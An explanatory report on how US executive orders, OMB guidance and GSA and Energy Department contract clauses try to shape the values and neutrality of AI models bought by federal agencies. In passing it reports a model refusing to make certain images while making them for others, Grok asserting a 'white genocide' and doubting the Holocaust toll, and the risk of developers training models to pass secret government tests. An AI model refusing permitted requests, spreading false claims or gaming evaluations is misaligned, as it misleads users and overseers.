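# How governments use contracts and infrastructure to shape the values of AI models

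## How a model's values are set and what a government can bargain with

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. The company that builds it decides much of how it behaves: which requests it refuses, how it treats questions people disagree on, and whose instructions it puts first when they conflict. These dispositions make up the model's values. A developer's alignment choices are its decisions about which values to aim for and how to train, write down and test them.

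Governments can shape those choices by law, as customers through the conditions they attach to what they buy, and as hosts through their control over the permits, land, electricity and computing power that developers need. The US government has used its position as a customer. In July 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14319 made "ideological neutrality" a condition of selling language models to federal agencies. In early 2026, Trump told agencies to stop using the products of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, after the company refused the military's contract terms.

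### From training data to usage policy

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, uses the example of a person asking whether euthanasia should be legal (OpenAI, 2025). A chatbot's answer to this question depends on several layers, and the developer can adjust each one separately.

A developer first gathers an enormous body of text, filters it and trains a network to predict it. If the text includes far more essays for legal euthanasia than against it, the network becomes more fluent in arguing for it than against it, before anyone has trained it how to answer. Changing the data is expensive because it requires a new round of training, and nobody can predict precisely how the new mix will affect a particular answer.

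Post-training turns the raw predictor into something that answers questions. The developer shows the network examples of good replies, has people or other models rate its attempts, and adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. At this stage the company largely settles whether the euthanasia reply takes a side or only lays out the arguments. The model's replies can still be biased in ways that a reader might miss. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* reports OpenAI's tests, which used about 500 prompts on 100 topics. When the model showed bias, it most often voiced a personal opinion, covered one side more fully or used charged language that agitated the user.

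OpenAI uses post-training to make its models follow its model specification. Under the October 2025 edition, the model was supposed to answer a moral question such as the one about euthanasia, by default, by describing the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. If asked whether genocide is justified or slavery should be legal, it was supposed to state clearly that these are wrong. OpenAI had to decide which questions belong in each group, and a government might well decide differently. A firmer rule in the same edition barred political persuasion aimed at a particular person or demographic group. The model could therefore write a general speech in favor of legal euthanasia, but not a letter designed to exploit the fears of elderly voters.

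Rewriting the specification does not by itself change the model. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI calls the Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and explains why its models depart from it. Training lags behind the text, sometimes teaches the wrong thing, never covers every situation, and can produce the right answers for reasons that fail in a new setting.

A system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message, is much easier to change. Whoever runs a service can rewrite its prompt in an afternoon, and the change affects only that service. A hospital could tell the model to say nothing about euthanasia beyond explaining local law, while a campaign for assisted dying could tell the same model to argue its case.

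Output filters are separate programs that check a question or a draft reply and can block it. For instance, a filter against self-harm might block a factual answer about euthanasia. These filters can block a one-sided answer but cannot make it more balanced.

The usage policy is a contractual list of things that customers may not do, and it does not change the model itself. According to the October 2025 Spec, OpenAI's policy forbade political campaigning and lobbying, including political messages generated at scale. A lobby group that ordered ten thousand speeches on euthanasia would break its contract, even if the model would write every one of them. To enforce the policy, the developer has to notice the breach and close the account.

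### Three different demands

A government that dislikes what a model does can ask its developer for quite different things, and public argument tends to run them together.

A government can ask the developer to change the trained model. Unless the company pays to build and maintain a separate version for the government, everyone who uses the model then gets the new behaviour, including people abroad who have no vote. A much smaller request is to change the instructions in the government's own copy, such as a system prompt for one agency's staff, which leaves the public product unchanged. A government can also ask the developer to drop a contractual limit on use, such as a clause against mass surveillance. That permits the customer to do more with the model without changing the model's dispositions.

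The contractual demand is for "any lawful use", a term that lets the government use a model for every legal purpose, even those the developer's usage policy forbids. This term was central to the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration and recent court papers call the Department of War. The term does not formally affect the developer's alignment choices, but the two are less separate in practice, because a model may refuse, or a filter may block, a use that the contract permits.

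OpenAI's own agreement with the department allows use "for all lawful purposes", but OpenAI also states that it runs the models only in its own cloud and keeps full discretion over the filters and other safeguards around them. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, considers what happens if a filter blocks a lawful use in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*. She concludes that which provision prevails depends on contract language that the parties have not published. This matters beyond the one deal because, if the department can insist that OpenAI remove the filter or retrain a model that keeps refusing, it can use a term about permitted use to demand changes to the model and its safeguards.

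### What developers treat as their own decision

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, and the new edition shows fairly exactly which decisions one developer keeps for itself. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company said it had reorganised the guidance around five values. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, and the others are harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains models to respect them. Businesses that build applications on the models direct those applications within the boundaries, and users direct the work within whatever room is left.

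Each principle in the Spec carries a level of authority, and the Japanese news report 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) explains who can override which:

- **Root:** no instruction in a conversation can override it.
- **System:** OpenAI sets it according to the product and the user's age, and neither application builders nor users can change it.
- **Developer:** the business that builds the application can change it.
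- **User:** a user can switch it off with an explicit instruction.
- **Guideline:** it gives way without an instruction when the context makes the user's wish plain.

Objectivity on disputed questions is a default that a customer can override. The model may take a side when asked, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, but otherwise it should approach questions objectively and not guess at what people want to hear. A federal agency that builds a chatbot on the model is in the same position as any other application builder. As an ordinary customer, it can already get much of what a government might want on political questions by instructing the model, without changing anyone else's.

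A government cannot bargain over the Spec's "red lines", which hold in every deployment and rule out using the models for violence, weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, child abuse, persecution or mass surveillance. Persecution and mass surveillance are mostly things that states do, so these rules affect government customers more than anyone else. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new texts and finds the red lines unchanged and the order of authority fundamentally the same. OpenAI has also promised never to use system messages to compromise objectivity on purpose in its own products, such as ChatGPT. A government that wanted ChatGPT to favor its views when answering the general public would be asking the company to break that promise. The promise does not cover a government agency's own chatbot.

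Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) observe in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that leading developers around the world have begun to publish specifications of this kind, with little independent guidance on how to write them. Microsoft issued its own in September 2026. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. The difference may affect bargaining, because it is easier for an official to ask for the removal of a numbered rule than to say what should be cut from a description of good character.

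Developers do not make these choices in isolation. *Intellectual freedom by design* presents objectivity by default as part of OpenAI's own design. Yet in its March 2026 account of the Spec, OpenAI named maintaining its "license to operate" as one of three goals to balance, and it listed policy, legal and global affairs staff among the people who weigh in on the text. A government's wishes can therefore influence the Spec without a contract. When a company's stated preference matches an official demand, as it does on neutrality, readers cannot tell from the published text which one shaped it. They can see how the text has changed, because OpenAI keeps a public log, and the October edition is the eighth since May 2024. The log covers only the document, and OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

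### How the US government buys AI

Federal agencies mostly buy under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's common rulebook for purchasing. An agency can contract with a developer directly, but it often buys through a reseller or a cloud company, which holds the contract and must pass some of its terms on to the developer, a requirement known as flow-down. Agencies can also order from schedules, the catalogues of pre-negotiated contracts that the General Services Administration (GSA) maintains for other agencies. Tillipman argues in Washington Technology that the purchasing route largely determines which side starts with more bargaining power.

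| Route | Terms at the outset | Room to change them |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial purchase (Part 12 of the regulation) | The vendor's standard terms, including its usage policy | The agency can request wider rights; the vendor must agree and often wants something in return |
| AI added to an existing software licence, such as Microsoft Copilot | The existing agreement | Little, short of reopening the whole deal |
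| GSA schedule | Whatever GSA negotiated in the master agreement | Very limited for the agency that places the order |
| Negotiated procurement (Part 15) | Terms tailored in negotiation | Broad, but slow and costly |
| "Other transactions" for research, prototypes and some production | Whatever the two sides agree, outside the regulation | As broad as either side's bargaining power |

The government most often acquires AI models through commercial purchase, where it accepts the usage policy by default, as it does other software terms. In 2025 the Department of Defense instead used "other transactions" for agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, which is one reason the terms of those deals were open to dispute.

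An agency that orders from a GSA schedule inherits its master agreement, so a clause that GSA places there reaches many buyers at once. US states do something similar through cooperative purchasing, where one state negotiates a contract and others adopt it.

The government does not habitually dictate terms when it buys AI. Tillipman thinks the more serious failure is that agencies buying on commercial terms struggle to obtain audit rights, data protections and safeguards against dependence on one supplier. Evidence from the states fits her view. In *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Jae Yeon Kim and Aniket Kesari analysed AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah and classed 77 per cent of the provisions as boilerplate. Only 5.3 per cent dealt with transparency and 2.4 per cent with fairness and accountability, although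 some of the contracts run for a decade or more.

### Buying, regulating and hosting

A regulation applies to every company within its scope, even those that want nothing from the state, while a purchase condition binds only those that sign the contract. Regulating requires a legislature or an agency with statutory authority, and in the United States an agency must usually publish a draft and take comments first. Officials can write a purchase condition quickly, negotiate it in private and let it lapse with the contract. Kim and Kesari recommend contract language to the states because it meets little political resistance and requires no new AI legislation. Their aims are transparency and fairness, but officials can use contracts just as easily for any other aim.

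The lighter procedure is justified because the seller can refuse. How freely it can refuse depends on what it would lose. Losing one customer's revenue is an ordinary business risk, but a supply chain risk designation also threatens business with other customers. This formal finding lets an agency exclude a supplier's products from its own systems and from its contractors' work. Tillipman warns that companies that fear this outcome have strong incentives to accept whatever terms the government demands.

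Governments also hold things that developers need and cannot easily get elsewhere. A large data centre needs construction permits, and often permits for water use and for emissions from on-site generators. It needs a site, and public land may be the quickest to obtain. It also needs a grid connection, whose timing depends on utilities and the public bodies that regulate them. Some developers, mainly smaller ones and university groups, also rely on publicly owned supercomputers. In each case, delay alone can harm a developer, so an official can apply pressure without refusing anything.

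When a government buys a model, the parties can limit their conditions to a particular version, group of users and set of instructions. In bargaining over infrastructure, however, the government offers a permit or a grid connection that serves the whole company. If it attached a condition about model behaviour to one of these, the developer would have no separate government copy to which it could naturally confine that condition.

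Most people would accept that a public agency can choose what its own staff use and decide what gets built on public land. But most users of these models are neither parties to the contract nor neighbours of the data centre. When does a government's influence as a customer or host become control over the values of a model that everyone uses?

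## What the 2025 federal order and its guidance require of models

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on 23 July 2025. The order binds federal agencies rather than developers. An agency may buy a large language model only if it was "developed in accordance with" two Unbiased AI Principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Almost five months later, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending and purchasing policy, told agencies in a memo what to put in their contracts.

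### The order

The order's official text, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), cites three incidents without naming a company. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and the Founding Fathers, when users asked for pictures. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people, though it made them for other races. A third asserted that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Trump blames "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI). His broad definition of DEI in AI includes both suppressing facts about race or sex and the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism.

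The first incident matches Google's image generator of February 2024. According to The Star's *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025), Google said it had overcompensated for the technology's tendency to produce lighter-skinned people. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, called the result "100% intentional". The disagreement matters because a breach of the neutrality principle depends partly on intent. By Google's account, its staff intended the correction but not the images of Black Founding Fathers that resulted, and the order does not specify whether intent applies to the correction or to the images.

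Trump wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how models sold to private customers work, but that as a buyer it must not procure models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. The order's text therefore covers only what agencies buy. At the signing, Trump went further and encouraged "all American companies" to reject "poisonous Marxism in our technology", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

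Under the truth-seeking principle, a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The neutrality principle requires models to be neutral and nonpartisan, and not to manipulate their answers to favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI". It also bars developers from "intentionally encod[ing] partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find them.

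Each new contract must also require the vendor to pay for decommissioning the system, or taking it out of service, if the agency ends the contract because the vendor failed to correct a breach within a reasonable period. This could cost the vendor more than losing the sale. Hickok (2026) notes in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that xAI agreed in September 2025 to supply its Grok model for 42 cents per agency. At prices like that, almost any decommissioning bill would exceed the fee.

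### What a vendor can cure by disclosure

A developer that instructs its chatbot to recommend carbon taxes can still comply with the rule against encoding judgments. If a user asks for the case for a carbon tax, the developer complies because the user prompted the judgment. If the developer publishes the instruction where users can easily read it, it complies because the judgment is readily accessible. It breaks the rule only if it hides the instruction and the chatbot recommends carbon taxes unprompted.

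Trump's directions to OMB support this reading, because they let vendors meet a requirement "to be transparent about ideological judgments" by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents. The Star quotes Neil Chilson, a Republican former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that the order "doesn't even prohibit an ideological agenda" and requires only that developers disclose how they steer the model.

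If Chilson is right, a developer that publishes a full model specification has already done much of what the order requires. OpenAI's Model Spec directs the company's models to call slavery wrong. That is a moral judgment, but any user can look up the instruction. The day after the signing, OpenAI said it believed its efforts to make ChatGPT objective already met the order's requirements.

The truth-seeking principle, however, has no exception for disclosure, so a developer that openly trained a model to deny the Holocaust would still violate it. The neutrality principle's sentence about manipulating responses to favor dogma has no such exception either. An agency could therefore accept the published carbon-tax instruction under the rule on encoding and still reject the model for lacking neutrality. Chilson's reading works only if disclosure satisfies the whole neutrality principle. The text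 permits that interpretation but does not clearly establish it.

It is also unclear who must see the disclosure. The exception applies to judgments accessible to the end user, but vendors give their documents to a contracting office, and a clerk using the chatbot has probably never seen them.

Even full disclosure may reveal little about behaviour. *Prompt Governance?* (2026), a review of research on system prompts, finds that the effect of an instruction varies with its phrasing, its context and the other instructions around it. A vendor can therefore submit a carefully drafted prompt while its model behaves differently. The review calls this a "compliance illusion". The rule against intentional encoding also does not cover slant that a model absorbs from its training text, however strong, if nobody put it there on purpose.

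### What the memo makes vendors hand over

Russell Vought, OMB's director, issued memo M-26-04 on 11 December 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline. The memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), restates both principles almost word for word but leaves out "such as DEI". It uses the word "woke" only when citing the order's title (Axios, *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI*), and the rest reads more like rules for high-risk contracts. But the order and its definition of DEI remain in force.

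Whenever an agency invites offers for a language model, it must request four items from the vendor:

- **An acceptable use policy**, the developer's usage policy under another name.
- **A model, system or data card**, in which the developer typically summarises training, known risks and test scores. Vendors need not produce all three kinds.
- **Resources for users**, such as tutorials and developer guides.
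- **A way to send feedback** about outputs that violate the principles. A general inbox is enough.

An agency could receive all four required items and still not know whether the model is neutral. The usage policy binds only customers. A card comes closest to showing neutrality, but Vought set no minimum level of detail for it. Hickok, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, reports that xAI's card for Grok 4.1 does not contain the word "bias". Cards also usually omit the system prompt, according to *Prompt Governance?*, so the required items normally leave out the first document the order mentions as a means of compliance.

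An agency can ask for more information if its planned use warrants it, and Vought suggests that chatbots for the public may warrant it. The agency can request the system prompts, details of the training steps that affect factual accuracy, the kinds of output that filters block, and the methods and results of bias tests, including tests with paired prompts on political topics. If the vendor did not develop the model, the agency can ask what the vendor added. Where practicable, agencies should avoid demanding model weights, the numbers that make up the trained network.

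The optional list also covers changes that a developer made to comply with "a government other than the U.S. Federal Government". That wording includes American states as well as foreign regulators. *Trump’s Woke AI Efforts Should Focus on the Real Problem*, from the free-market think tank R Street, describes Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination as the kind of DEI-inspired rule that worries the think tank. An agency could ask what a developer had changed to comply with that law.

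Vought tells agencies to identify the relevant documentation requirements as "material to eligibility and payment". This helps justify ending a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a breach. It also increases the vendor's legal risk under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that knowingly submit false claims for government money. The label applies to the documents rather than to any measured level of neutrality, so a vendor is most clearly at risk if it withholds or misstates a document.

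Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) correctly emphasises that the guidance bars no particular model and only makes agencies demand information. But the order still forbids agencies to buy a model that does not comply, and they must use the information to decide whether it does. Vought's memo gives no test or pass mark for that decision.

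### Which purchases the memo covers, and for how long

The memo applies to new solicitations and orders. Agencies should also amend existing contracts "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before using an option to extend them. Hickok calls this treatment of existing contracts a massive loophole because most leading developers already had them. xAI's agreement ran for 18 months from September 2025, so Grok could stay outside the new terms until about March 2027 unless the agreement was amended earlier.

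Models that an agency acquires under a free, open-source licence are exempt from the requirements, although the agency should check them against the principles before use. The memo also exempts national security systems, such as those for intelligence and military operations, but encourages agencies to apply it to them where practicable. The exemption does not cover everything the Department of Defense buys. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the department issued template contract language on 20 October 2026 and told its buyers that compliance was mandatory.

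For image generators, agencies need only use the guidance to inform their document requests, and only where practicable. Crowell & Moring point out that this is odd, since the order cites pictures of historical figures as a problem.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and create a process for staff to report violations. *Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (McInerny and Brandon, 2026) set out the Interior Department's procedures in January, including a duty to obtain enough information from vendors to judge compliance. OMB's memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless the OMB director decides otherwise. The order has no expiry date, so if the memo lapses, agencies would still have to buy compliant models but would lack a common list of documents to request. A bill in Congress, H.R. 4873, would write the order into statute, according to AI Law Wiki's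 *Executive Order 14319*.

### A chatbot bought through a reseller

A federal health agency that wants a chatbot to answer the public's questions might choose a reseller that has added its own system prompt to another company's model.

The agency first requests the four compulsory items. The reseller can write a tutorial and open an inbox itself, but it needs the usage policy and model card from the developer. Because the public will use the chatbot, the agency also asks for the system prompts and bias tests. The reseller hands over its own prompt. The developer provides a summary of its test results but keeps its prompt private. Vought acknowledges that the available information depends on how willing the developer is to cooperate through an intermediary, and he lets agencies take that into account. The agency decides it has enough information and signs the contract.

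Some months later, an employee asks the chatbot why maternal death rates differ by race. It lists several explanations that researchers have proposed, including systemic racism. The employee reports the answer as a violation through the agency's own process. A member of the public might be able to report it only to the vendor's inbox. Hickok objects that reporting to the vendor lets a company with a conflict of interest decide how to handle complaints. Her objection is weaker for agency staff, because the memo requires a separate process for them.

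An official now has to decide whether the answer broke the contract. If the research supports the explanation, truth-seeking favours including it, with suitable uncertainty. But the order's definition of DEI lists systemic racism among the concepts that a model should not incorporate, which favours leaving it out. The official would also need to know where the answer came from, because an instruction in the reseller's prompt to emphasise racism would be evidence of intent, while an answer that emerged from the training text would not.

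If the official finds a breach, the reseller gets time to correct it and can rewrite its prompt or add a filter. It cannot retrain the model, so a deeper change depends on the developer. The contract may give the agency more power than the order alone. For example, the clause in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) lets the government withhold payment if the vendor doesn't correct a breach in the time allowed, and it binds subcontractors at every tier. It also requires neutral answers unless the user requests a perspective. It makes no exception for judgments that the developer has disclosed, so a vendor could not rely on publishing its prompt to comply.

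If the reseller still does not satisfy the agency, the agency can terminate the contract and charge the reseller for decommissioning. The employee's report may matter again at this point. *Flag On The Field* (Lee, 2026) warns contractors that such reports could support claims for breach of contract and under the False Claims Act.

### Objections to the wording

Critics with different politics complain that developers cannot tell in advance what the principles require. The Center for Democracy and Technology called neutrality an "impossible, vague standard" that the administration could use for its own ideological ends. R Street warns that the definitions could change from one administration to the next. In August 2026, a coalition that included the privacy group EPIC (2026) objected to similar language in GSA's draft contract terms. The draft required "historical accuracy" and "objectivity"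 without explaining how a developer should implement or measure them. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* that GSA removed most of the wording that October, which the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman took as a sign of "how unworkable this requirement is".

The order's defenders can argue that its looseness is deliberate, since Trump directed OMB to account for technical limitations, avoid being too prescriptive and let vendors take different approaches. R Street concedes that this flexibility could restrain overreaching officials. Chilson, responding to comparisons with China, says the order does not dictate any particular output. Chinese regulators approve models before release and require developers to filter out banned content. Jim Secreto, a former Biden administration official, grants that the American method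 is softer but still considers it coercive, because he expects companies to censor themselves to keep federal money.

Chilson is more convincing on whether the order prescribes answers, since it contains no list of banned facts and requires no filters. But the latitude it gives vendors also gives officials discretion. One contracting officer may accept a generic model card, while another may use the same wording in the order to reject a model whose answer has angered the White House. The Brennan Center's *How Trump's AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025) raises this possibility with the question of what would happen if an offensive reply went viral.

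Grok is an early test of how the order is enforced. Hickok's organisation and others told OMB that the model violated the order because it had claimed there was a "white genocide" in South Africa and cast doubt on the Holocaust death toll. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a Senate subcommittee that responses containing antisemitic conspiracy theories "would be subject to the procurement restrictions". Yet in March 2026 Hickok wrote that the administration kept expanding Grok's use. This is good evidence of weak enforcement, but showing favouritism would also require a case in which officials penalised another vendor for comparable outputs.

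Other critics object that the neutrality rule is itself partisan. DEI is the only dogma it names, and all three incidents cited in the order offend conservatives. David Sacks, the Trump adviser who helped design the order, told reporters that "really DEI is the main one", and he credited the conservative activist Chris Rufo with helping to define "woke". *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (2026) argues that such contestable criteria let the government use federal contracts to discipline developers whose models pursue progressive goals on social identity.

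The ban on partisan judgments can naturally be read as applying in every direction, with "such as" introducing only an example. Kratsios told the senators that the administration took accuracy seriously "no matter what type of bias" was involved. This reading fits the memo fairly well, because the memo drops the example, so a model that pushed conservative dogma would violate the same sentence. It fits the order less well, because the order treats the mere incorporation of certain left-wing concepts as a distortion and lists no right-wing equivalents. A developer trying to guess how an official will judge a borderline answer has only that list to go by.

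## How the requirement was written into contracts

The order and OMB's memo bind agencies. A vendor has to do only what its contract requires, so how far it must follow the two principles depends on the clauses that agencies write.

GSA's clause 552.239-7001 has the widest reach because it can go into the schedule contracts. GSA released a first draft on 6 March 2026 and a second on 17 June. At the end of September it issued the final text as a class deviation, an authorised departure from its purchasing rules that officials can use before formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use the clause at once and had to use it from 19 October. GSA planned to add it to the schedule contracts on 6 November, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

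### Three versions of the GSA clause

The March text is GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) compares it with the June draft, and Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) describes what changed by October. "No change reported" means that these comparisons don't mention a change.

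| Term | Draft of 6 March | Draft of 17 June | Deviation effective 19 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow both principles; names "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as a dogma; bans intentional partisan judgments | Contractor must ensure that the model follows the principles; no mention of DEI | "Reasonable efforts" at accurate and objective factual answers; the principles survive in a duty to supply documents |
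| Right of use | Irrevocable licence for "any lawful Government purpose"; no refusals based on the vendor's discretionary policies | Licence only for the contract's purposes and the model's commercial features | No change reported |
| Government testing | Automated tests at any time, including for "unsolicited ideological content" | No change reported | Automated tests of the same subjects |
| Suspension | Until the vendor resolves performance issues | Same as March | "At any time" |
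| Flow-down | Contractor answers for every company that provides, operates or licenses the model | Separate terms for four roles, from developer to service provider | Terms pass to subcontractors that handle government data |
| Notice of changes | Within seven days of identifying a change that materially increases bias or weakens guardrails | No change reported | Within seven days, on similar grounds |
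| Cost of termination | Reasonable decommissioning costs, without a cap | A cap, and liability only after written notice and a failure to correct | Cap of 25 per cent of the affected order |

The neutrality wording softened unevenly. GSA's first draft copied the order's principles but left out its exception for judgments that users prompt or can readily find. A developer that openly instructed its chatbot to recommend carbon taxes could have cited that disclosure in its defense under the order, but not under this clause. The draft also required the contractor to make its system follow, on request, any OMB directive on AI issued during the contract. However, the contractor only had to make "commercial efforts" to meet these requirements.

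In June GSA made the rule more even-handed by removing the reference to DEI, but also made it harder to satisfy by requiring contractors to ensure that a model followed the principles. Many contractors resell or configure models that other companies train. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell to the government, replied that such contractors "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality" (quoted in Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

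The October text requires a contractor to use reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" the model to respond to factual questions, put accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty. It drops the ban on partisan or ideological judgments. A reseller cannot train the model, so its reasonable efforts probably amount to choosing a model carefully and writing a sensible system prompt. For a developer, the word "train" still covers alignment choices, but mainly those about accuracy, which most developers already pursue.

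### What became of the "any lawful purpose" licence

GSA's March draft brought the military's "any lawful use" term into civilian purchasing. Under the draft, the model "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the contractor's or developer's discretionary policies. GSA added that this did not require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights. A developer could therefore have kept a refusal it had trained into the model, but would have had to remove a filter or system prompt that produced the same refusal. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements* (2026) also concludes that the term would have affected filters and other guardrails that act while the model runs. A developer determined to keep a limit would have had a reason to train it into the model instead of using a filter.

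The draft let an agency and a vendor renegotiate the licence for a particular order, but not the terms on neutrality, testing or suspension.

Small companies would have carried much of the risk. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have had to vouch for its model provider's compliance with the whole clause, even though it had accepted the provider's terms through a click-through agreement it could not negotiate. After industry objected, GSA delayed the draft and, according to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026), took comments until 3 April.

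The June draft let the government use the model only for the purposes in the contract or order, and only with its commercially available features. The Professional Services Council, which represents contractors, welcomed the narrower licence (PSC 2026). Will lists many differences between the June and October texts but none in the licence, so the broader version appears to have been dropped permanently.

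The final clause still overrides a vendor's conflicting policies and terms of service, as the Wiley alert explains. An agency could argue that a use described in its contract prevails over the vendor's usage policy. But the vendor would know about that use before signing, whereas the March licence would have covered any lawful purpose an official thought of later.

### Which objections GSA accepted

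GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft. Palantir, which sells data and AI platforms to the government, wanted the whole rule withdrawn. It argued that GSA had no authority to make a government-wide rule, and that holding a platform responsible for another company's "probabilistic AI system" was irrational. GSA went ahead with the rule but narrowed who has to comply.

*GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) pointed out that the June draft's terms would have reached developers and cloud operators that had never signed the main contract. Nvidia objected on behalf of companies that publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Such a publisher may never see government data or know that an agency uses its model. "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship," Nvidia wrote. In October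 GSA largely adopted that view. A company now counts as a subcontractor only if it handles government data in connection with the contract.

Nvidia's principle suits data protection, the clause's main subject, but is a poor fit for neutrality. The company that decided how an open-weight model handles disputed questions may have no obligations to the government. The same could be true of a developer whose closed model runs entirely in another company's cloud. The main contractor remains responsible for implementing the clause, even though it may have had no part in those decisions.

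Civil liberties groups had focused on the principles themselves. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Will that the "really scaled-back version" would do much less harm, though he thought an administration with a political agenda could still interpret it broadly. Jessica Tillipman, the procurement scholar, responded to the removal of the principles with "Hallelujah" but pointed out that GSA was limited in what it could do while the order remained in effect.

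That limit matters because Vought's memo requires any order for a language model to include terms on compliance with the principles. An agency that buys through GSA may conclude that the October clause, with its request for documents, meets this requirement. A more cautious agency may add its own neutrality clause, and the vendor would then face the kind of obligation it faced before GSA softened the text.

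### Tests, suspension and notice

Under the October clause, the contractor's duty concerns factual answers, but GSA may run automated tests for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and anything else the government chooses. GSA did not define ideological content. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but worries that "unsolicited ideological content" could become a pretext for excluding content that officials dislike.

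A model could fully meet the contractor's duty and still do badly on such a test. The government could then stop using the model, because the final text lets it suspend use at any time. In the two drafts, suspension depended on performance issues and lasted until the vendor resolved them, so the final text gives officials more discretion over suspension than the March draft did.

Suspension also costs a vendor more than it used to. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, reports that Anthropic's government-wide deal of 27 October replaces a $1-per-user price with usage-based charges and no minimum purchase. OpenAI had made a similar change a month earlier. When an agency pays only for what it uses, the vendor's income from that agency stops on the day of the suspension.

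The March draft treated benchmarks and test methods as government data and did not require officials to disclose them. There is a legitimate reason to keep the questions secret, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass them. But a developer that also doesn't know what counts as a good answer has to guess what the government wants, and the safest guess is whatever the current administration is likely to prefer. GSA could publish the scoring rules and a sample of questions and keep the rest private.

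The duty to report changes is more precise. The contractor must give notice within seven days of identifying a change that materially increases biased output, weakens guardrails or makes answers worse. Zava (2026) observes in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that this is not advance warning, because the change may already be live. The notice must describe the purpose of the change, how the contractor evaluated it and any harm found. Before replacing a model, the contractor must also make reasonable efforts to let the agency try the successor alongside it, for 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one.

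Unlike the one-off documents in OMB's memo, these terms let officials follow a model's values over time. They also commit GSA to a different view of guardrails from the one in its March licence. The first draft would have removed refusals based on company policy and required a warning whenever a vendor weakened its safety limits, but only the warning requirement remains.

The cap on decommissioning costs depends on the value of the order, so an agency that paid little for a model can recover little. An agency that took up xAI's 2025 offer of Grok for 42 cents could recover at most about 10 cents if the October clause governed the order. With usage-based pricing, the cap rises as the agency uses the model more, so the vendor of a heavily used model risks owing more.

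### The Department of Energy's stricter clause

On 8 May 2026 the Department of Energy sent its contracting officers an acquisition letter with a clause titled "Ensuring Unbiased AI Principles". The order forbids developers to intentionally encode partisan judgments, but the clause goes further. It also requires that a model not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. A slant that the model absorbed from its training text would therefore break the contract even if the developer didn't intend it.

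The words "any viewpoint" are hard to apply literally. A model disadvantages a viewpoint when it calls slavery wrong without being asked for an opinion, or when it explains why the earth is not flat. Because the clause also requires factual, grounded answers, it should protect the answer about the earth, but it offers less protection to the one about slavery.

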